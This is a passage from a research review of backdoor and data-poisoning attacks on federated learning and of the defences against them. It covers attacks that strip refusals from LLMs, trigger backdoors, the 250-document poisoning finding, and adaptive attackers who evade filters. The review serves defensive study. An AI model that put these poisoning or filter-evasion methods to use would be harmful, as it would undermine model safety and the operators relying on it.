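Li and colleagues avoided the sampling problem by having all 15 clients take part in every round. They tested four safety-trained models, which at first gave harmful answers to fewer than four per cent of harmful requests. In most of the LoRA tests, one or five malicious clients raised this share above 70 per cent within 20 rounds. With two other methods, which train less than 0.01 per cent of the model's weights, the share typically ended between 40 and 60 per cent. These methods also taught the model its intended task less reliably.

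The tests of the defences used Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, with three malicious clients. The 12 honest clients trained on medical exam questions, on mathematics problems, or half on each. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered, which was 1.3% before training.

| Aggregation | All medicine | All mathematics | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 83.5 | 49.5 | 77.5 |
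| Median | 84.5 | 40.5 | 80.0 |
| Geometric median | 83.5 | 46.5 | 76.0 |
| Divide-and-conquer | 1.0 | 85.5 | 82.5 |
| ClippedClustering | 0.0 | 3.0 | 81.0 |

ClippedClustering, which clips updates and groups them by similarity, worked well when all honest clients had the same subject and failed completely when they did not, possibly because no group was then a majority. With mixed data, six of the 15 clients train on medicine, six on mathematics and three on harmful answers. Divide-and-conquer may fail on mixed data because the direction in which the updates differ most separates medicine from mathematics, so the rule discards honest clients. This does not explain why divide-and-conquer also failed when all honest clients worked on mathematics. The table appears to show one run per setting, so small differences could be due to chance, but the gap between 3 and 81 per cent is unlikely to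 be.

In another test, the malicious clients left after the first few rounds, and the share of harmful answers hardly changed while the honest clients kept training on medical questions. These questions include no harmful requests, so the model had no refusals to relearn from. Wang and colleagues' attack on rare 7s persisted for the same reason. Honest clients' data affect safety even without an attack. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), a model trained by ten honest clients had a safety score of 95 when they included safety examples in their training and 38.5 when they did not. The paper's own attack adds refusals instead of removing them, in order to bias the model. A server that only checks whether the model refuses harmful requests would not detect this attack.

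### Filters designed for adapters

In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) repeated Ye and colleagues' experiment with two newer models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. For Llama 3.1, the judge's score fell from 75.8 per cent without attackers to 20.8 with two malicious clients among ten and 14.8 with three. Multi-Krum, the best of seven existing defences, raised the score with three malicious clients to 20.6. The server again picked three of the ten clients per round, so this test was also unfair to rules that need an honest majority.

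Tao and colleagues nevertheless found that honest and malicious updates differ. Before federated training starts, the server simulates both kinds of client and trains a linear classifier on their labelled updates. During training, the server gives less weight to clients whose updates the classifier labels as malicious. With three malicious clients, the best version of this defence raised the judge's score to 77.1 per cent, and the score stayed between 75 and 77.3 per cent with two to five malicious clients.

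This can be consistent with the lack of visible groups in Ye and colleagues' data. In the earlier example of a model with a million weights, each weight has a standard deviation of 0.01 and two honest updates have a squared distance of about 200. If malicious updates are shifted by 0.1 along one direction, their squared distance from honest ones rises only to 200.01, which no comparison of distances would reveal. But along that direction the shift is ten standard deviations. A server can find the direction if it has labelled examples, which Krum and FoolsGold do not have.

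The classifier learned from different examples in the same datasets that supplied the clients' data in the tests, so the results show that it recognises a familiar kind of attack. Tao and colleagues add that it transfers poorly to other base models, requires clients to start from the same random adapter, and becomes less accurate as training changes the shared model. Two versions therefore stop revising a client's score after 20 rounds, so a client that turned malicious later would keep its good score. The best version has each client train a second adapter only for inspection, but an attacker who controls the client's software could train that adapter on harmless data.

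*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers attacks with triggers. Its filter links clients whose updates point in nearly the same direction, describes each client by its position in the resulting network, and excludes those whose positions are unusual. Like FoolsGold, it relies on attackers resembling each other more than honest clients do. All ten clients took part in each round, and up to four were malicious. The table shows how often, in per cent, Llama 2 gave the attacker's answer for one of five kinds of attack.

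| Attacker's aim | FedAvg, no trigger | FedAvg, trigger | FLAME, trigger | FedGraph, no trigger | FedGraph, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with harmful requests | 44 | 48 | 43 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer negatively | 0 | 71 | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse ordinary requests | 0 | 50 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Misjudge the tone of a text | 51 | 73 | 79 | 34 | 46 |

Under FedAvg, the first attack worked almost as well without the trigger, so an operator who tested the model's refusals would have noticed it. The second and third stayed hidden until the trigger appeared. Chen and colleagues claim that FedGraph consistently reduced attack success below 10 per cent, but in their tests the success rate reached 21 per cent for harmful requests and 29 to 50 per cent for misjudged tone. Even without the trigger, the model gave the attacker's answer to 30 to 50 per cent of the texts in the tone test, so most of that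 remaining success is probably not due to the backdoor. A single attacker would be harder to catch than several, as with FoolsGold.

### Poisoned data without a malicious client

An attacker may not need to control any client. Companies often fine-tune models on text from the internet or from paid contributors, so poisoned examples can reach many honest clients at once. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) tested this with ten honest clients and two models with seven billion weights each. When poisoned examples made up 10 per cent of the training data and were spread across the clients, the trigger worked 93 to 99.5 per cent of the time. At two per cent, it still worked more than 70 per cent of the time.

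Krum and FreqFed, a filter that analyses the frequency components of updates, kept attack success close to zero when fewer than half the clients held poisoned data, but both failed when more than half did. The theorems about robust aggregation do not cover this case, because they require fewer than half the clients to be Byzantine and count any client with corrupted data as Byzantine, even if its owner is honest. *ProtegoFed* (2026) addresses the same problem by looking for poison in the data instead of the updates.

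### The 250-document result

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute examined how much poisoned text an attacker needs when one organisation trains a model centrally (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text, as is usual. They tested a simple backdoor meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

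The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. For that model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.00016 per cent. The experiments covered 72 models, with three training runs per setting.

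Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. They did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later safety training that commercial models receive, or whether more complex behaviours require more poisoned documents.

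For federated learning, the result casts doubt on the idea that a large honest population dilutes a few attackers. If the server picks 1,000 of ten million phones in each of 1,000 rounds, about one phone in ten takes part. To get 250 poisoned documents into training, with one on each phone, an attacker would then need to reach about 2,500 phones, or 0.025 per cent of the total. *Back to the Drawing Board* treats data poisoning on up to 0.1 per cent of phones as plausible.

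However, nobody has shown that the number also applies to federated training. Souly and colleagues' experiments had no clients, no averaging of separately trained models and no clipping or filtering. Zhao and colleagues did use federated training, and attack success rose from below 1% to above 60% as the share of affected clients grew from 10% to 40%. But the total amount of data presumably stayed the same, so the number would have risen with the share, and their experiment cannot separate the two effects.

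The result is also consistent with the theorems for Krum and the median. The 2,500 phones would almost always be a minority in a round, as the theorems require, but a trigger in 0.00016 per cent of the text hardly affects the average loss.

There is still little direct evidence on large federated models. Most of these studies used 10 or 15 clients, which is closer to a group of institutions than a network of phones. Dao and colleagues limited their shared benchmark to models with fewer than 20 million weights.

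## Repairing the model after aggregation, and combining defences (2018–2026)

If malicious updates get past the aggregation rule, the server can try to repair the model afterwards. Ye and colleagues did this by fine-tuning a poisoned language model on the server's own examples. Researchers first developed such repairs for image classifiers that one company trains for another, because the buyer receives a finished network and has no updates to inspect. Repair is compatible with secure aggregation because the server can work on the shared model without seeing individual updates. But it requires correctly labelled data, which a federated server normally doesn't have.

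### Pruning units that ordinary data leave idle

Each unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and typically outputs zero if the sum is negative. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on the observation that triggers often activate units that stay at zero on clean data, which fits the conjecture that backdoors use spare capacity. The defender runs clean examples through the network and ranks the units of one late layer by their average output. The defender then removes these units one by one, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean examples has fallen by a set amount.

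Pruning the first units has no effect, because neither clean nor triggered images use them. The defender next removes the backdoor's units, then units that the main task needs. Without knowing the trigger, the defender cannot tell when the backdoor is gone, so they keep pruning until accuracy falls. In the experiments, the backdoors failed only after the defender had removed 68 to 82 per cent of the layer's units.

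An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into the same units as the main task, so that pruning damages both. In a face-recognition model with such a backdoor, pruning disabled the backdoor only after accuracy had fallen below 23 per cent.

Fine-tuning on clean data has the opposite weakness. Suppose a unit outputs $\max(0, s - 0.9)$, where $s$ is 1 when the trigger is present and at most 0.5 otherwise. On clean images the output is zero and stays zero if the weights change slightly, so the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights is zero. Fine-tuning therefore leaves the unit unchanged, although weight decay would still shrink its weights slowly. If the backdoor shares its units with the main task, clean images activate them and fine-tuning can change them.

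Liu and colleagues therefore pruned first and fine-tuned afterwards. They tested this on a face recogniser triggered by sunglasses, a spoken-digit recogniser triggered by a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign detector triggered by a sticky note. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. In the last column, the attacker had prepared for pruning.

| Model | No repair | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Both | Both, prepared attacker |
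|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spoken digits | 77 | 13 | 44 | 2 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 99 | 35 | 92 | 29 | 37 |

With both steps, accuracy on clean data fell by at most 0.2 percentage points and sometimes rose. The traffic-sign figures are higher partly because any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker.

Liu and colleagues did not claim a guarantee, and noted that an attacker might find weights from which fine-tuning leads to a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) reports that pruning lowered accuracy on clean data more than it lowered the success of the paper's attack, no matter how many units the defender removed.

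Pruning could also harm honest clients with unusual data. A unit that responds only to the clerk's unusual 1s is idle on ordinary digits, so the defender would remove it early, and accuracy on the clean examples would not show the loss.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A year later, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, proposed working out what the trigger looks like. They describe a trigger by a pattern $p$ and a mask $a$, which sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel. The altered image is

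$$x' = (1 - a)\,x + a\,p.$$

For each label $y$, the defender searches for the smallest mask that makes the model give that label to images of every other class:

$$\min_{a,\,p}\ \sum_x \ell\big(f(x'),\, y\big) + \lambda\,|a|,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $|a|$ is the total size of the mask, and $\lambda$ sets how much a large mask counts against a solution. If a white square of nine pixels makes the model answer "bird", the search for "bird" should need about nine pixels at most. Other labels might need 60, because the image has to be changed until it really resembles another class. A label with an unusually small mask probably has a backdoor.

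To remove the backdoor, the defender adds the reconstructed trigger to clean images, keeps their correct labels, and fine-tunes the model on them. The trigger activates the backdoor's units during training, so the gradient is no longer zero. According to *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (2024), the model stops associating the trigger with the attacker's label because the trigger appears on correctly labelled images from different classes. The defender can instead prune the units that the reconstructed trigger activates.

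The method assumes that most labels have no backdoor. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) lists two further assumptions, that the trigger covers a small area and that it works on images of any class. Even for some small triggers, the reconstruction was scattered and too large, although later versions improved this by penalising large or ragged masks. *Narcissus* (2022) reports that reconstruction also tends to be inaccurate when the trigger extends over the whole image. The method does not suit edge-case backdoors, since a 7 from an old church record, for example, has no added pattern to reconstruct.

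Lian and colleagues compared the three repairs on federated models that four attackers had poisoned with a small pattern. The server had only 100 clean CIFAR-10 images. Each figure is a percentage averaged over five runs.

| Network | Repair | Accuracy before and after | Attack success before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Pruning and fine-tuning | 85.7 → 80.4 | 87.0 → 85.6 |
| ResNet-18 | Fine-tuning | 85.7 → 80.5 | 87.0 → 86.0 |
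| ResNet-18 | Neural Cleanse | 85.7 → 79.2 | 87.0 → 20.9 |
| VGG-11 | Pruning and fine-tuning | 82.4 → 76.6 | 81.1 → 83.3 |
| VGG-11 | Fine-tuning | 82.4 → 76.6 | 81.1 → 83.2 |
| VGG-11 | Neural Cleanse | 82.4 → 72.8 | 81.1 → 27.7 |

The first two repairs lowered accuracy by more than five points and left the backdoor almost intact. These results are much worse than Liu and colleagues', and the small number of images may be one reason. A hundred images are only ten per class, so fine-tuning on them can easily make the model worse on other images. Lian and colleagues also tried only one configuration of each repair. But Wang, Yao and colleagues also found that *Fine-Pruning* quickly reduced the accuracy of one of their traffic-sign models.

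### Why filters and repair each leave a gap

In *Hammer and Anvil*, first released in September 2025 and revised in 2026, Fenaux and colleagues argue that filters and repair fail against opposite kinds of attack. They describe an attack by its deviation, the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. With $n$ clients, $f$ of them malicious, $H$ the honest clients and $M$ the malicious ones,

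$$\delta = \left\lVert\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in H}\Delta_i\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{f}\sum_{i\in M}\Delta_i\Big] \right\rVert.$$

Filters and robust aggregation rules (the "anvil") work best when $\delta$ is large, because the malicious updates are then easy to tell from the honest ones. Repair (the "hammer") is most effective when $\delta$ is small, since fine-tuning can remove a weakly planted backdoor before changing much else in the model.

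Suppose a filter stops every attack with a deviation above 5, and repair by fine-tuning removes every backdoor with a deviation below 3. A deviation of 2 would get past the filter if there were no repair, and a deviation of 6 would survive the repair if there were no filter. When both are used, the attacker has to stay between 3 and 5. If a better repair removed every backdoor with a deviation below 6, no attack would survive both defences. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some filter and some repair overlap in this way, but they have no proof.

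Under a plain mean, the malicious updates shift the result by $(f/n)\,\delta$ on average, so the theory is not quite right to treat attacks with the same deviation as equally hard to repair. One attacker among 20 with a deviation of 8 and eight of the 20 with a deviation of 1 both shift the result by 0.4, leaving the same shift to repair, but only the lone attacker is easy to spot. The two thresholds must therefore depend on the number of attackers.

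Fenaux and colleagues also claim that every filter or robust rule removes the backdoor once the malicious updates deviate far enough. This cannot be true of norm clipping, because an update beyond the bound has the same effect as one exactly at the bound. Their own attack on the median of means, which is bucketing followed by a median, succeeds with updates much longer than the honest ones. The claim is more plausible for filters that discard whole updates.

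### Tests with a fully informed attacker

Most of the filters described so far did well in their developers' tests, but the attackers in those tests usually knew less than they might have. Fenaux and colleagues' attacker sees every honest update first, so he can simulate the server's decision and search for the most harmful update it would still accept. He uses all the influence allowed by a rule that only limits influence, and if the server tries to repair the model, he plants the backdoor so firmly that removing it would ruin the model.

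The tests used CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and a ResNet-18 network. A defence apparently counted as broken when attack success exceeded 50 per cent. The Multi-Metrics filter scores each update by three measures of its distance from the others and keeps the best-scoring 30 per cent. The table gives means over three runs.

| Defence | Attackers needed | Attack success with that number, per cent | Attack success with eight attackers, per cent |
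|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 90.5 | 100.0 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 1 | 87.5 | 98.7 |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6 | 98.3 |
| Median of means | 2 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9 | 99.3 |

FLAME, which clusters updates by angle, then clips them and adds noise, narrowly failed with two attackers, so its rank is less certain than the others'. Main-task accuracy stayed between 76 and 88 per cent throughout.

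Clipping did much worse in Fenaux and colleagues' tests than in Sun and colleagues' tests, where honest clients could hold the targeted images with correct labels. Fenaux and colleagues write that a clipping bound tight enough to stop their attacker would greatly reduce the model's accuracy.

These numbers describe the worst case, and an attacker who cannot see the honest updates would probably need more clients. The tests are still useful for comparing defences, because a filter that depends on secrecy may fail once the attacker learns how it works.

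Fenaux and colleagues write that their attacks break 13 defences with at most four attackers, but they ran only seven of these attacks. They give the other six, including one against AlignIns, only as formulas. Their reasoning is plausible, since each untested defence resembles a tested one or includes one as a component. One of the untested defences combines pruning and fine-tuning, and they expect it to fail because both are repairs with the same weakness.

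### Filtering first and fine-tuning afterwards

In the combined defence, the server first applies a filter or robust rule, then fine-tunes the model on trusted images. It uses an existing method, super-fine-tuning, which varies the learning rate and starts with large steps. In federated models, these steps often destroyed the weights, so Fenaux and colleagues limited the length of each gradient. The server makes up to 100 passes over its images and keeps the version with the highest main-task accuracy.

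The next table gives the results on CIFAR-10. Attack success and accuracy are for the number of attackers that broke the defence, or for eight attackers if eight did not break it.

| Rule before fine-tuning | Attackers needed without fine-tuning | Attackers needed with fine-tuning | Attack success, per cent | Main-task accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 1 | 1 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
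| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9 | 83.5 |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7 | 79.1 |
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 | 26.9 | 76.0 |
| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 | 13.7 | 74.9 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | more than 8 | 35.5 | 79.6 |

Krum and fine-tuning each failed against a single informed attacker, but together they withstood eight. All three combinations that withstood the attacks start with a rule that discards whole updates. Rules that only limit an update's influence did worse, which is consistent with the objection that they don't remove a backdoor however far the update deviates.

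The three successful combinations also worked when the honest clients' data differed, where attack success was between 12.6 and 37.9 per cent, and on MNIST, where it was between 11.7 and 37.1 per cent. Against four older attacks that did not adapt to the defence, attack success with eight attackers was between 3 and 4 per cent in 11 of 12 tests. The exception was model replacement against Krum with fine-tuning, at 21.7 per cent.

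Much of the backdoor therefore survived under the adaptive attacks. At a 35.5 per cent success rate, an attacker who tries five different images has about an 89 per cent chance that at least one works, if the attempts are independent. The defence would not count as successful for a face-recognition lock.

Accuracy also fell by more than the "minimal degradation" that Fenaux and colleagues describe. With eight attackers, it was 84.6 per cent under the plain mean and 74.9 to 79.6 per cent under the three combinations. The filters caused part of this loss. Adding fine-tuning lowered accuracy by about five points with FLAME and four with Krum, and raised it by one with Multi-Metrics. When the honest clients' data differed, accuracy under the combinations was 70.1 to 74.3 per cent.

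All of this depends on 2,000 trusted images, or four per cent of the training data. An average client held 2,400, so the server is in effect one more honest client. Using more images brought little improvement. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the images could come from a trusted client, from users who agree to share theirs, or from public collections. A hospital that runs the server for a consortium could use its own records. Public collections are riskier because an attacker might poison them.

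The three successful combinations need to compare individual updates, so an operator who uses secure aggregation cannot run them without modification. The operator can still use clipping with fine-tuning, which raised the number of attackers needed from one to four, if clients prove that their updates are short, as in RoFL. Protected hardware like that of Rieger and colleagues could in principle let a filter inspect the updates without revealing them.

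The tests of the combined defence may also have been easier than those of the individual filters. Fenaux and colleagues reuse their existing attacks against the combination, arguing that the best attack on a filter is also the best attack on that filter followed by repair. This holds only if an attack's success depends solely on how far its updates deviate from the honest mean, but two updates at the same distance can plant backdoors that survive fine-tuning to different degrees. *Neurotoxin*, for example, places a backdoor in weights that honest training seldom changes. An attacker who chose, from the updates a filter accepts, the one whose backdoor was most likely to survive repair might do better than any in these tests. The experiments also use only two small image datasets and an artificial trigger pattern, and they include no adaptive attack on the combined defence by an independent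 group.

### Several attackers and a split trigger

The number of attackers matters in these tests, and earlier research often confused its effect with that of splitting the trigger among them. In a distributed backdoor attack (DBA), each malicious client trains on only one piece of the trigger, and the attacker later uses the whole trigger. Studies reported that splitting the trigger made backdoors stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect. But the original comparison was between four attackers with one piece each and a single attacker with the full trigger, so the split attack also sent more malicious updates.

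Lian and colleagues separated the effect of adding attackers from the effect of splitting the trigger among them in 875 training runs, 20 of which failed. The runs came in matched sets with the same clients, data and random selection of clients. One set might compare a lone attacker with the full trigger, four attackers with the full trigger, and four attackers with one piece each. Adding attackers raised attack success by between 7.5 and 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both groups' training settings were equally well tuned.

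They also repeated the original experiment, in which attackers send scaled updates one after another. After 100 rounds of honest training, the split trigger's success rate was still 8.5 percentage points higher than that of a lone attacker who had taken part once, which agrees with the original claim. But when four attackers all used the full trigger, their success rate was 22.8 points higher than the lone attacker's. A lone attacker who took part four times came within 6.1 points of those four. Most of the reported benefit of splitting therefore came from sending more poisoned updates.

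Splitting a trigger into pieces changes what the model learns. In models trained on the pieces, the most effective single piece worked a median of 86 per cent as often as the whole trigger, compared with 19 per cent in models trained on the whole trigger. A defence that removed the response to the whole trigger could in theory leave one of the pieces working. Lian and colleagues checked 15 papers on attacks and defences and found that none had tested for this, though it never happened in their own repair experiments.

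They did find that some split triggers survive repair better. The table shows the attack success rate for the whole trigger on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, before and after Neural Cleanse.

| Position of the pieces | Full trigger in training | Split trigger in training |
|---|---|---|
| Close together | 87.0 → 20.9 | 86.4 → 11.7 |
| Far apart | 85.7 → 35.4 | 92.7 → 58.4 |

When the pieces were far apart, the split trigger kept 23 points more of its success than the full trigger, although it had started only seven points ahead. It was ahead in all five runs, by between 13.0 and 47.7 points. This may be partly because Neural Cleanse looks for a small, compact pattern, but Lian and colleagues do not settle on a cause. They moved the pieces apart and towards the edges at the same time, so they cannot tell which change mattered.

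When the pieces of the trigger were close together, splitting it did not help the attackers get past filters. On CIFAR-10, the split trigger had a success rate of 8.8 per cent against FLAME, compared with 27.7 per cent for the full trigger. Against Multi-Krum, the rates were 3.0 and 9.4 per cent.

Each setting had only five runs, and if splitting made no difference, all five would still point the same way about once in 16 times. Lian and colleagues also designed the repair tests and the tests with separated pieces after seeing their main results, and they call this evidence exploratory. It still suggests a gap in the tests of *Hammer and Anvil*. Fenaux and colleagues report attack success below four per cent for DBA under all three successful combinations, but they do not give results for single pieces or different layouts. Their server also had 20 times as many clean images as the one in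 Lian and colleagues' repair tests, so neither study shows how well the combined defence would remove a widely spaced split trigger.

### Whether the combined defence contradicts the impossibility arguments

If the conjecture in *Hammer and Anvil* is true for every backdoor, it seems to conflict with the case of the clerk whose handwritten 1s look like 7s. In that case, an attacker can send the same update as the clerk. Fine-tuning does not help, because both updates produce the same model, which the server then repairs in the same way.

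This argument applies only when the server has no other information about the inputs, so the experiments do not contradict it. Fenaux and colleagues' server has 2,000 correctly labelled images of the same ten classes that the clients use. The attacker adds a pattern to ordinary images, and the trusted data show how to classify these images without it. No honest client needs the model to respond to the pattern, so the server can remove that response without removing knowledge that clients use. This fits Khaddaj and colleagues' point that a defence needs some assumption to distinguish planted features from natural ones. Here the assumption is that the trusted images represent everything the model should know.

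That assumption is weakest for rare natural inputs. If a type of input makes up 0.1 per cent of the data, a random sample of 2,000 images contains two examples on average, though about 14 per cent of samples contain none. If it makes up 0.01 per cent, about 82 per cent of samples contain none. The server's operator could collect rare examples, but would have to know which ones to look for and how to label them correctly.

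Without such examples, fine-tuning might leave an edge-case backdoor in place, because nothing in the trusted data contradicts it, or it might erase the backdoor along with whatever the model had learned from honest clients about similar inputs. The filter may already have excluded those clients, as Krum did in the experiments with airline pictures. Fenaux and colleagues did not test edge-case backdoors or measure accuracy separately for honest clients with rare data. The four or five points of accuracy lost to fine-tuning with Krum and FLAME could therefore be spread evenly over all clients or fall mostly on those with rare data.
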